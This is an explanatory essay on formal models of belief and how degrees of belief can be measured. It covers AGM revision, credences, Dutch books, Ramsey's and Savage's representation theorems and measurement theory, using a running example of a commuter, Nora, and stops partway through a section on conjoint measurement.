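# Measuring what people believe: formal models of belief and the empirical methods that test them

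## What is a belief state, and what does it mean to measure one?

To believe something, in the ordinary sense, is to take it to be true. People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, and some because of others, so losing one belief can mean losing several. A person's belief state is everything they believe at a given time, including how firmly they hold each belief and how their beliefs are connected. Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of belief states. Psychologists and economists have devised procedures for finding out what particular people think, from survey questions to bets for money. Measuring a belief state means using one of these procedures to fill in one of these models with an actual person's beliefs.

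Most formal models treat what a person believes as a proposition, and a proposition as a set of possibilities. Suppose a commuter, Nora, has opinions about whether it will rain tomorrow and whether her train will be late. There are four possibilities: rain and a late train, rain and a punctual train, a dry day and a late train, and a dry day and a punctual train. The proposition that it will rain is the set containing the first two.

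### Five descriptions of one commuter

The models differ in how much structure they assume. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a draft introduction to the subject, starts from a distinction made by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. We can call a room warm, call it warmer than another room, or give its temperature, and we can describe opinions in the same three ways.

The classifying description uses outright belief, which is taking a proposition to be true. The best-known model of this kind, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, represents a person's belief state as a consistent set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Suppose Nora believes that it will rain and has no settled view about the train. Because her set contains "it will rain", it also contains "it will rain or the train will be late" and "it will rain or the train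 will be on time". If the morning turns out dry, she has to give up the belief in rain. If she then keeps the first of these two sentences, she must conclude that the train will be late, whereas keeping the second would mean concluding that it will be on time. Logic alone does not determine which she should give up, so the model also includes an ordering of her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, an adequate picture of a belief state must include the person's dispositions to change their beliefs as well as a complete list of the current ones.

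Comparative confidence describes a person as more confident in one proposition than in another, without using numbers. Nora is more confident that it will rain than that the train will be late, and more confident that the train will be late than that it will be on time. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician and a founder of the subjective theory of probability, proposed axioms for such orderings, which Konek sets out in *Comparative Probabilities*. Nora must be more confident in a tautology than in a contradiction, and at least as confident in anything as in a contradiction. Her comparisons must be transitive and cover every pair of propositions. Under the last axiom, quasi-additivity, adding a possibility incompatible with both sides of a comparison to each side must leave the comparison unchanged. Nora may therefore be more confident in rain than in a late train only if she is also more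 confident in "rain, train on time" than in "dry, train late", since the two comparisons differ only by the shared case of rain with a late train. Many people would fail to compare every pair. Konek gives the example of someone who has no opinion about which of two future metal prices is more likely to pass a given mark, and who is not equally confident in the two either.

A credence is a degree of confidence, usually represented by a number from 0 to 1. A credence function assigns a credence to every proposition, and the credences for the four basic possibilities determine all the others. The table also lists ranks, which belong to the last of the five models.

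| Possibility | Nora's credence | Nora's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, train late | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dry, train on time | 0.15 | 1 |
| Dry, train late | 0.05 | 2 |

Adding up the rows gives Nora a credence of 0.80 in rain and 0.65 in a late train. We can add them because her credences obey the three axioms of probability: no proposition has a credence below 0; a proposition true in every possibility has credence 1; and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. Conditionalization is a further rule, for updating credences after learning something. If Nora becomes certain that it is raining, and learns nothing else, her new credence in a late train should be her old credence in rain and lateness together divided by her old credence in rain, which is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If she learns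 instead that the day is dry, the same rule gives 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

Credences are coherent when they agree with at least one probability distribution. This definition applies even when a person has reported only a few credences. If Nora's credence is 0.80 that it will rain and 0.65 that the train will be late, her credence that both will happen must lie between 0.45 and 0.65 for the three to be coherent.

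The traditional case against incoherence is a set of bets called a Dutch book. Suppose Nora's credence in rain is 0.80 but her credence in no rain is 0.30, and she is willing to bet accordingly:

- She pays 80p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 30p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not.
- She has paid £1.10 and collects exactly £1 whatever the weather.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general result that, for any betting odds that violate the probability axioms, there is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. A converse theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, shows that no such set exists for odds that satisfy the axioms, within limits on the number and kind of bets. How much this proves about belief is disputed. Nora can decline to bet, and if a bookmaker took the other side of each bet, she would be sure to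 gain. The theorem is about odds, so it applies to her credences only to the extent that they determine the odds she would accept.

A single number can also seem too exact. A commuter who has taken the same train for ten years and a visitor who has never seen the timetable might both say the chance of a delay is "fifty-fifty", and a credence of 0.5 would describe them alike, even though the commuter has much more evidence. This difference between thin and ample evidence is the usual motive for imprecise credence, which represents confidence by an interval or by a set of probability functions. Philosophers sometimes picture the set as a committee whose members each hold exact opinions. A set of functions holds information that a list of intervals loses. Suppose every member of Nora's committee puts the chance of a late train at 0.75 if it rains and 0.25 if it does not, but their credences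 in rain range from 0.60 to 0.90. Their credences in a late train then range from 0.55 to 0.70. Because the two intervals overlap, someone who knew only the intervals could not tell which event Nora thinks likelier, even though every member of the committee is more confident of rain than of a late train.

The last model, ranking theory, grades disbelief in whole numbers. Nora does not disbelieve a possibility with rank 0, and higher ranks stand for firmer disbelief. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among its possibilities, and she believes a proposition outright when its negation has a rank above 0. In the table, a dry day has rank 1, so Nora believes that it will rain. A late train and a punctual one both have rank 0, so she suspends judgement about the train. If she learns that the day is dry, she subtracts that rank, 1, from the rank of each dry possibility. This leaves "train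 on time" at 0 and "train late" at 1, so she comes to believe that the train will be on time. The ranks thus determine the choice that logic left open in the AGM model. Huber's *Belief and Degrees of Belief* interprets the rank of a proposition as the number of independent, minimally reliable informants who would have to assert it before the person stopped disbelieving it.

If outright belief is defined as credence above some threshold, a person with reasonable credences can end up with inconsistent beliefs. A threshold of 0.7 fits Nora, who believes in the rain at 0.80 and is undecided about the train at 0.65. Suppose she also has a credence of 0.99, for each of the next 500 trains, that it will run, and treats them as independent. Her credence that at least one will be cancelled is then above 0.99, so she believes of every train that it will run and also believes that some train will not.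 This is a version of the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Some philosophers respond by giving up the demand for consistency, and others by giving up the threshold. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* surveys the positions that beliefs are nothing over and above credences, that credences are really beliefs about what is probable, and that people have both attitudes and neither reduces to the other. Researchers who measure only belief or only credence are taking a side in this dispute, or at least leaving something out.

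### From ideal reasoners to people

Most of these models began as accounts of how a perfectly rational agent would manage its opinions, and they still make idealized assumptions. A consistent set of beliefs closed under logical consequence contains infinitely many sentences, most of which nobody has ever thought of. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the AGM model by reading the set as what a person is committed to believing. This preserves the logic, but the set then describes Nora's commitments rather than what a psychologist would hope to find in her head. Probabilistic models are similarly idealized, because logically equivalent sentences express one proposition and must get one credence, however long it would take a person to see that they are equivalent. Huber says bluntly that the probability calculus does not adequately describe people's opinions, citing the work of the psychologists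 Daniel Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, and treats it as a theory of what those opinions ought to be.

According to Jackson, early writers on credence generally defined it as coherent and exact, and often left unclear whether they were describing real people. Many philosophers now think of credences as states of actual people, and accept that these states may be "fuzzy, messy, irrational, and incoherent". This change matters greatly for measurement. If credences were coherent by definition, incoherent answers could only show that the person had no credences or that the questioner had failed to find them. If credences can be incoherent, the answers might also be accurate.

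Titelbaum separates two principles. The descriptive principle is that people have attitudes that numbers can usefully represent. The normative principle is that rationality places constraints on those attitudes that resemble the laws of probability. Nora's confidence could have numerical structure and still break every one of those laws. Whether it has that structure depends on facts about Nora, and a model's elegance is poor evidence of those facts.

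### Two senses of "measurement"

The word "measurement" has two meanings in this literature, which Elliott (2024) distinguishes in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*. Measuring mass can mean assigning numbers to masses so that relations between the numbers mirror relations between the masses. It can also mean putting a particular object on a pan balance to find out how heavy it is. Elliott calls the first "quantitation", a term borrowed from the philosopher Mario Bunge, and contrasts it with elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out an agent's beliefs from answers, choices or other behaviour.

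Quantitation concerns what Nora's 0.80 represents. It might represent where she ranks rain among other propositions by confidence, how she would bet, or how much evidence it would take to change her mind. If it represents only the ranking, the fact that 0.80 is four times 0.20 has no meaning, because any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well. Philosophers approach such questions through representation theorems, proofs that relations meeting stated conditions can be represented by numbers. Elicitation starts instead with someone asking Nora how sure she is.

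Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Nora might answer "80" every time a survey asks her, without anyone knowing whether the step from 60 to 80 represents the same difference in confidence as the step from 40 to 60. A theorem might define exactly what 0.80 means but give us no way to find out whether it is true of her. Elliott argues that a theory can be right to assume relations such as "more confident than" even if they are not directly observable, and compares them to length. If each rod in a row is longer than the one before by an amount too small to notice, neighbouring rods look equal, but the last is visibly longer than the first. We attribute this to the limits of our eyesight and do not conclude that equality of length is intransitive.

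De Finetti identified credences with betting odds, so on his view Nora's odds cannot misrepresent her credence. Few philosophers now accept this. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about which mountain stands across the valley but is indifferent among all things and so has no bets to offer. Most people do have preferences, but the case shows that credence and betting are different things, so a procedure that uses bets to measure credences can go wrong.

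### Reliability, validity and response models

Psychologists have long tried to measure quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety, and they have standards for judging such measurements. Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, proposed applying those standards to the elicitation of probabilities.

A procedure is more reliable the more consistently it gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. If Nora hears nothing new about the weather but says 80 per cent at seven o'clock and 55 per cent at eight, the question is unreliable, unless her confidence changed in between. Whitcomb, Önkal and colleagues, in *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes*, tested repeated judgements that people gave as numerical probabilities, pie diagrams and odds, and remarked that no comprehensive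 study of their reliability existed. A finer scale is not necessarily more reliable. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* (1996) found in two data sets that seven-point rating scales were as reliable as a scale from 0 to 100.

A procedure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Suppose Nora answers every question about rain by reading the figure off her weather app, whatever she privately thinks. Her answers could be perfectly repeatable, but they would vary with the app and not with her credence. The example also shows why the meaning of "measures" matters. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, compares three theories of measurement. One of them, classical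 test theory, defines a person's "true score" as the average result over imagined repetitions of the test, so Nora's true score would be the app's figure, however far it was from her own opinion. Another, latent variable theory, treats the attribute as an unobserved cause of the answers, so the answers can be consistently wrong.

Treating belief as a hidden cause calls for a response model: an explicit account of how a belief, plus noise and bias, produces an observed answer or choice. Suppose it is a dry morning, so that Nora's credence in a late train is 0.25, and someone asks the most she would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the train is late. Lateness would force her to take a taxi, so a little extra money is worth more to her in that case, say *k* times as much. For small sums, and if she maximises expected value, her top price *p* is the one at which possible gain and possible loss balance.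 With *c* for her credence:

*c* × *k* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *c*) × *p*, so *p* = *kc* / (*kc* + 1 − *c*).

With *c* at 0.25 and *k* at 3, the price is 50p. A questioner who took that price at face value would put Nora's credence at 0.5, twice its actual value. A fuller model would add a noise term, since Nora might say 45p one day and 55p the next, but averaging over many days would remove the noise but not the bias. The formula alone also cannot recover her belief from one price, because someone with a credence of 0.5 and no need of a taxi would also pay 50p. Distinguishing the two cases takes another observation, such as Nora's price for a bet on whether the same train ran late on some dry day last month. She never found out whether it did, and she no longer has any reason to care. If she thinks the train was as likely to be late then as now, that price should be 25p.

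## What makes a number for a belief meaningful?

We can ask whether it means anything to call Nora's 0.80 four times her 0.20. The same question arises for physical quantities, and the general answer is the representational theory of measurement. The theory has had little influence on how researchers question people, but it settles when a numerical statement about credences has any content.

### Lengths and temperatures

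We can compare two straight rods by laying them side by side, and combine them by joining them end to end, without using numbers. A scale of length gives each rod a number so that longer rods get larger numbers, and two rods joined together get the sum of their separate numbers. This is possible because rods behave like numbers in the relevant ways, which Elliott lists. For example, the comparisons are transitive and cover every pair, and joining the same rod to each of two others never changes which is longer. By the representation theorem for length, such conditions guarantee that a mapping from rods to numbers can preserve this structure. An accompanying uniqueness result specifies how much the mapping could have differed.

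Scales of length can differ only in their unit. Changing from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so a rod that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero point as well as the unit. Australia's record high of 50.7°C is more than double Antarctica's 19.8°C, but in Fahrenheit the records are 123° and 68°, and the first is less than double the second. Whether one temperature is twice another therefore depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. For example, the Australian record is about halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water in either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

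In the technical sense, a numerical statement is meaningful if its truth does not depend on which of the equally good scales we use. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by the changes they allow:

| Scale | Example | Allowed changes | What survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that keep the order | Order |
| Interval | Temperature in °C or °F | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Order and ratios of differences |
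| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive number | Order, ratios of differences and ratios |
| Absolute | Number of people in a room | None | Everything |

Even "twice as long" depends on a convention, because we don't have to represent joining rods by adding their numbers. We could give a one-metre rod the number 2 and multiply whenever we join rods, so a two-metre rod would get 4 and a four-metre rod 16. The four-metre rod's number would then be the square of the two-metre rod's, but the scale would record the same facts about the rods. Elliott concludes that we must choose the kind of numerical representation, including the operation that stands for joining, before we can ask which statements are meaningful.

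### Starting from comparisons of confidence

One way to apply this to belief, which Elliott calls the epistemic approach, uses only relations among a person's opinions. It replaces "at least as long as" with "at least as confident as". Instead of joining two rods, it joins two propositions that cannot both be true into the proposition that one or the other is true. De Finetti's quasi-additivity axiom corresponds to the rule about joining the same rod to two others. He conjectured that his axioms guaranteed a matching probability function, but in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved him wrong with an ordering built from five basic possibilities.

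A horse race shows how such an ordering can arise. Horses A, B, C, D and E are running, and exactly one will win. Suppose a punter starts with probabilities proportional to 39, 9, 20, 29 and 60. His comparisons then include these four:

- A (39) is likelier to win than B or D (38).
- C or D (49) is likelier than A or B (48).
- B or E (69) is likelier than A or D (68).
- C or E (80) is likelier than A, B or D (77).

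Suppose the punter now reverses the last comparison and keeps all his others. No other group of horses has a total between 77 and 80, so his ordering is still transitive. The two groups share no horse and together include every horse in the race, so quasi-additivity does not link this comparison to any other. The new ordering therefore satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms, but no probabilities fit it. Across the four comparisons, each horse now appears as often on the favoured side as on the other, so the probabilities on the two sides must add up to the same total. To match the punter's opinions, the favoured side would have to add up to more.

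The solution is to rule out such patterns directly. Conder and Slinko, in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, credit Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with an infinite set of "cancellation" conditions that does this, and in 1964 the logician Dana Scott stated the requirement more simply. His axiom concerns any two equally long lists of propositions that contain the same number of truths however things turn out. If someone is at least as confident in each item on the first list as in its counterpart on the second, leaving aside the last pair, she must be at least as confident in the last item on the second list as in the last item on the first. The punter's comparisons violate this axiom. Scott proved that, for a finite set of propositions, complete comparisons match at least one probability function exactly when they satisfy this axiom and two undemanding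 ones, that nothing ranks below a contradiction and that a tautology ranks above a contradiction.

Many different credences can fit the same comparison. If all we know is that Nora is more confident of rain than of a dry day, her credence in rain could be any number between 0.5 and 1. Which number it is affects what she should do. If she can choose either £1 if it rains or £2 if it stays dry, and she cares equally about money in both cases, she should choose the first at a credence of 0.8 and the second at 0.6.

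Larger orderings can also fail to determine a unique probability function. Elliott gives two functions over four possibilities, one assigning 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.72, the other 0.03, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.71. Both order all sixteen propositions identically. But "the second or fourth" and "the third or fourth" are independent on the first function, since 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and not on the second. Independence here means that learning one would not change the credence in the other. If the numbers represented only the ordering, there would be no fact about whether a person with that ordering treated the two as independent.

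Comparisons with a fair coin narrow the range. Suppose Nora is equally confident in each of the eight possible sequences of three tosses. We ask whether she is more confident that it will rain or that one of six named sequences will come up, and then repeat the question with seven. If she is more confident in rain than in the six but less confident in rain than in the seven, and her comparisons as a whole satisfy Scott's axiom, her credence in rain must lie between 6/8 and 7/8, even though she never gave us a number. Ten tosses, with 1,024 possible sequences, would let us locate her credence to within a thousandth if she could make such fine comparisons.

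The equally likely sequences work like the marks on a ruler, and they also give meaning to ratios of confidence. Nora is twice as confident in A as in B if she is exactly as confident in A as in the disjunction of two incompatible propositions, each of which she finds as likely as B. This definition doesn't refer to money or anything else she wants.

Representing someone's beliefs with a probability function assumes a great deal about their logic. If one proposition entails another, every probability function gives the second at least as high a probability as the first. So no probability function fits someone who is sure of Euclid's axioms but doubts one of his theorems. This is the problem of logical omniscience, and it affects everyone, since nobody sees all the consequences of what they believe. Yet such a person can surely be much more confident in one thing than in another.

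One proposed solution adds impossible scenarios to the set of possibilities, so that the axioms can hold in a scenario where the theorem fails. Elliott argues that this disrupts the addition the numbers depend on. With enough impossible scenarios, combining those where one proposition is true with those where another is true no longer gives a set that corresponds to anything a person could believe. He instead redefines combining so that it applies to propositions the person herself treats as incompatible, whether or not they are logically incompatible. The resulting numbers add up and allow some logical lapses, though he concedes that the gain is limited. A tautology must still come at the top of her ordering, and if a contradiction comes at the bottom, full logical omniscience returns.

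### Starting from preferences

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, took a different approach in an essay published in 1931. He thought that being told how strongly we ought to believe something is unhelpful until we know what believing it that strongly means. He therefore wanted "a purely psychological method of measuring belief" (quoted in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*). He assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes the difficulty as separating what belief and desire each contribute to a choice. If Nora turns down a bet, she may doubt that she will win or she may not want the prize.

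Ramsey separates belief from desire by measuring desire first. He does this with a proposition for which he can determine the person's credence without knowing how much they want anything.

1. Suppose Nora would rather spend the weekend by the sea than at home. We offer her the sea if a coin lands heads and home if it lands tails, or the other way round. If she finds the two offers equally good, her credence in heads is 0.5. This works only if heads and tails make no difference in themselves to what she wants, a property Ramsey called ethical neutrality.
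2. The coin lets us compare differences in value. Take four outcomes, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If "*a* if heads, *d* if tails" is as good to Nora as "*b* if heads, *c* if tails", then *a* and *d* together are worth as much to her as *b* and *c* together. So *a* is better than *b* by the same amount as *c* is better than *d*.
3. We give the weekend at home a value of 0 and the weekend by the sea a value of 10, and look for nine outcomes in between that divide the distance into equal steps. An evening at a concert, say, comes out at 7.
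4. Let *p* be the proposition that a football team Nora does not follow will win tonight. She finds the concert for certain exactly as good as "the sea if *p*, home if not". With *c* now standing for her credence in *p*, 10*c* + 0(1 − *c*) = 7, so *c* is 0.7.

In general, her credence is the difference in value between the sure outcome and the worse prize, divided by the difference in value between the better prize and the worse prize. The scale of value has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale, but changing them does not change the credence, so within this model credence is on an absolute scale. For example, if we multiply all the values by 9 and add 1, the sure outcome is worth 64, the better prize 91 and the worse prize 1, and her credence is still 63/90, or 0.7.

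The method works only if Nora is consistent. If the prizes are worth 8 and 2 instead of 10 and 0, the gamble should be as good to her as a sure outcome worth 6.2. Otherwise the two calculations will give different credences. The method also needs many outcomes to compare with the gamble, but it can still give bounds when there are fewer. If Nora prefers the football gamble with the original prizes to an outcome worth 6, but prefers an outcome worth 8 to the gamble, her credence is between 0.6 and 0.8. Ramsey did not expect more precision than this. He compared working out the mathematics in full to "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

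Ethical neutrality is a bigger problem, because most propositions people have opinions about also matter to them. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete and offers a replacement that doesn't need ethically neutral propositions. His later version uses only gambles whose prizes include the circumstances in which the person would receive them, such as the prize "a weekend by the sea after the team has won".

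Leonard Savage, an American statistician, wanted a complete theory of decision, and in 1954 he replaced Ramsey's simple gambles with "acts". An act assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in, and Savage assumed that people have preferences among all such acts, even bizarre ones. He defined comparative confidence in terms of these preferences. Nora is more confident in rain than in a late train if she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if the train is late. Further axioms ensure that she can divide the possibilities as finely as a long series of coin tosses would, so that exactly one probability function fits her comparisons.

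Savage's method thus relies on comparisons of confidence, and it reintroduces the requirement of logical omniscience. Ramsey's method determines the credence in each proposition almost independently of the rest, requiring only that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The person who doubts Euclid can therefore have credences in Ramsey's sense.

Savage also had to assume that a prize is worth the same whichever state occurs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent people for whom this is false. It was false for Nora on the dry morning when a late train would have meant a taxi, so Savage's theorem would assign her a credence of 0.5 in lateness instead of her actual 0.25.

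### Do the numbers describe the person?

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that very different numbers can fit the same preferences. We can replace each of Nora's credences with nine times itself plus one, so that 0.7 becomes 7.3 and 0.3 becomes 3.7. Under a new rule for valuing gambles, we multiply each prize's value by the new number for its condition, subtract the prize's value, and add up the results. The gamble on the football now scores 73 − 10, or 63. The concert, treated as a gamble that pays 7 either way, scores (51.1 − 7) + (25.9 − 7), which is also 63. The two are still equally good, and the new rule reproduces all her other preferences. Zynda suggested that we might therefore accept as real only what the two sets of numbers have in common, which he took to be which things she is more confident of than others.

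Elliott replies that this standard would rule out the order too. We can apply any reversible transformation to the credences, even one that scrambles their order, and still represent the same preferences if we adjust the rule to compensate. Physicists could likewise replace force, mass and acceleration with stranger measures and rewrite Newton's law to match, but nobody would conclude that mass has no ratios. The same is true of length, which can be measured on a multiplicative scale. If we keep the rule of expected value fixed, ratios of credences are meaningful, because any change to the credences that altered those ratios would require a different rule. We therefore have to interpret the numbers for belief together with the numbers for desire and the rule that combines the two.

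Meacham and Weisberg raise a more basic problem. Someone whose preferences fit the axioms can be represented as maximising expected value with certain credences, but this does not show that she has them. Similarly, a cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank teller without being one. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old credences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise observes that these theorems do not show that the probabilities they construct are the person's degrees of belief.

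Something must connect the numbers in Savage's theorem to people's actual degrees of belief, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every candidate fails. The connection might be an empirical claim that people's preferences obey Savage's axioms, but the evidence is against it. People systematically violate one of the axioms in choice problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that suggest people habitually violate transitivity. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Claiming only that people approximately obey the axioms does not help much when rival theories approximate their choices better. The claim could be limited to what would be true of people who did obey the axioms, but we have never met such people and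 so have no evidence for it. The connection might instead be a definition, with "credence" meaning whatever number the theorem delivers. Most of us would then have no credences, and the word would no longer refer to what we wanted to measure.

Elliott accepts that the theorem cannot show that anyone has the credences it assigns, but he thinks it was never meant to. Ramsey began with a psychological theory of how belief and desire produce action, and the theorem explains what the numbers mean if that theory is roughly right. If the theory is wrong, we can use a better one. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, multiplies the value of a prize by a "decision weight" that depends on both credence and attitude to risk. On that theory, Nora's indifference between the concert and the gamble would show only that her decision weight for *p* is 0.7. Her credence might be 0.8,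 and we would need further assumptions about her preferences to separate it from her attitude to risk.

This is a good answer to the cash machine example, but it makes the meaning of "0.7" depend on disputed psychology. Meacham and Weisberg's evidence still counts against using Ramsey's formula on actual people without correction. Comparisons with the coin could reveal the error. If Nora is more confident that the team will win than that one of six named sequences will come up, and her comparisons are coherent, her credence is above 0.75, whatever number the formula gives from her choices among weekends.

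Ramsey's method fails at step 1 for Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk, who is indifferent between all outcomes. Two such monks could have different credences about the mountain across the valley and yet have exactly the same preferences. If such monks are possible, the case refutes a once popular form of behaviourism, which holds that credences are nothing over and above preferences.

Elliott denies that measuring belief through preference requires reducing belief to preference. We can represent momentum as the product of mass and velocity without supposing that mass consists in momentum. Two stones lying on the ground both have zero momentum, but one may still be heavier. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) starts from Ramsey's remark that the degree of a belief is "a causal property of it", roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. A causal property need not show itself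 at every moment. The monk's credence of 0.7 is a state that typically makes people value gambles in a certain way, and it would do so in her if she began to care about the prizes. Until then, her choices and bets won't reveal it, so anyone who wants to know what she believes about the mountain will have to ask her.

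## Why have theories of belief outrun measurement?

Ramsey's method for measuring belief appeared in print in 1931, Savage's axioms in 1954 and Scott's in 1964. There are still many more theorems about these models than data on which of them fits a particular person. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested several reasons, some better than others.

### Norms without data

Perhaps the theorists did not need data. If the laws of probability are rules for how opinions ought to fit together, people who break them don't refute them, just as people who add badly don't refute arithmetic. Models of ideally rational agents are also useful in computer science, as Jackson notes, whether or not any human resembles them. And if Nora's belief set in the AGM model records only her commitments, as Levi proposed, the model can include many things she has never thought about.

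Not all the founders thought like this. Ramsey was explicitly looking for a psychological method. When Carnap proposed "credence" as a technical term in 1962, he called it a psychological concept and said that investigators should establish it from people's behaviour under uncertainty, for example in games of chance. Applying a norm to someone also requires facts about that person. We cannot tell Nora that her opinions are incoherent, or help her to correct them, until we know what they are. The normative aims of many theorists explain why they were in no hurry to measure belief, but not why those who did want data got so little.

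### Axioms and noisy answers

The representational theory of measurement should have helped. According to Elliott, its founders wanted it to explain how numbers can represent things that are not numbers, and to guide the design of measuring procedures. For the second purpose, they built the theory on "empirical relational systems", in which everything can be observed, as when we lay rods side by side to compare their lengths. An experimenter would check the axioms by observation and use the proof of the representation theorem as a guide to assigning the numbers.

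Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, argues that the theory grew out of experiments. Psychologists had been building scales of subjective loudness since the 1930s, partly because engineers needed better estimates of industrial noise, and the theorists wanted to know when such scales were legitimate. In one kind of experiment, a listener hears two tones and produces a third that seems halfway between them in loudness. The listeners' results depended consistently on which tone came first, so a model of what they were doing could not assume that order was irrelevant, as it is when averaging two numbers.

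Theory has also guided experiment. In 1996 Louis Narens worked out the conditions that must hold for the numbers people give to sounds to count as more than words. One is a kind of commutativity, where, for example, making a tone three times as loud and then twice as loud should produce the same tone as doing so in the opposite order. Ellermeier and Faulhammer reported a successful test of this condition in 2000. The same question applies to Nora's "80", since she could use number words for her confidence even if they don't behave like numbers.

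Rizza's examples counter the claim that measurement theory has no contact with experiment, but they come from perception research, where experimenters can play the same tones repeatedly. Rizza also accepts that calibration and error are not an integral part of the mathematics, and that physicists do not build their scales by checking axioms against raw observations.

In Elliott's account, error is the main obstacle to the second job. The punter whose comparisons among five horses fit no probabilities made one odd judgement. It concerned two groups of horses whose chances, by his original probabilities, were 80/157 and 77/157, about two percentage points apart. If he had misheard the question rather than changed his mind, that one slip would have turned an ordering that fits a probability function into one that fits none, and the axioms don't distinguish a slip from a considered opinion. A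 study with hundreds of close comparisons would contain many slips.

The people who developed the theory knew this. The philosopher Patrick Suppes observed in *Measurement problems of theory and application* that the structures mathematicians study are nearly all infinite and free of error, which makes them awkward to apply in the social sciences. Luce (1996), in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory*, suspected that treating error might require methods quite distinct from the classical ones, and thought that scientists had seen only a small part of the possible applications.

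In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff wrote about abstract measurement theory and "the revolution that never happened". Michell (2009), in *Quantitative psychology and the revolution in measurement theory*, quotes him as saying that it "has not yet occurred". A year later, Cliff called the evidence for interval scales in mental testing "not compelling because of the amount of error involved" (quoted in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*). McGrane (2015), in *Stevens’ forgotten crossroads*, likewise finds that the abstract theory has had little practical influence outside mathematical psychology and the economic theory of utility.

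Elliott advises keeping the two jobs separate and using the theory only for the first. He quotes Henry Kyburg's remark that the "theory of measurement is difficult enough without bringing in the theory of making measurements". This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to know what 0.80 means, but it doesn't provide a way to make the measurements.

Error need not have made this kind of measurement impossible. Since Gustav Fechner's work on sensation in 1860, psychologists have also built scales from how often people give each answer, so inconsistent answers are useful evidence. If the punter favours one group of horses over another 55 times out of 100, his confidence in the two groups probably differs only slightly, and if he favours it 99 times, the difference is probably large. Drawing these conclusions requires a response model, which the axioms do not supply.

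### Is confidence a quantity?

A more radical explanation is that belief is not quantitative, so no procedure could measure its strength. *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (Michell, 2000) divides measurement into two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether an attribute is quantitative, by designing a test whose result would differ if it were not. The instrumental task is to devise a standard procedure for assigning numbers. Michell argues that specialists in mental testing went straight to the second task for abilities, personality traits and attitudes, without ever seriously attempting the first. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) adds that they hardly recognise that there is a hypothesis to test.

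Michell puts much of the blame on Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. By that definition, Nora's "80" is a measurement without any further test. Given this definition, McGrane is not surprised that psychologists now have tens of thousands of "measures", while the international system of physical units has fewer than a hundred. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Michell's work, points out that measurement theory had made it possible to test whether a questionnaire measures a single quantitative attribute, but that psychologists conspicuously failed to use such tests.

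We can describe such a test for belief. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement, for attributes that we cannot join end to end like rods. It uses trade-offs between two factors that together determine a third, as Nora's confidence in an event and the value of a prize together determine how attractive a bet is. Suppose she has no other stake in the events and makes these two judgements:

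- £10 if a certain horse wins is as attractive as £20 if the day is dry.
- £20 if it rains is as attractive as £40 if the horse wins.

Suppose the attraction of a bet is the value of the prize multiplied by some number for the event. Then the horse and the £20 cancel out, and she must find £10 if it rains exactly as attractive as £40 if the day is dry. We can check this without knowing any of her credences. If she fails the test, and the failure isn't just a slip, no numbers of this kind describe her preferences. If she passes this test and others like it, we have evidence that her preferences reflect a number for each event, though that number might be a decision weight rather than a credence.

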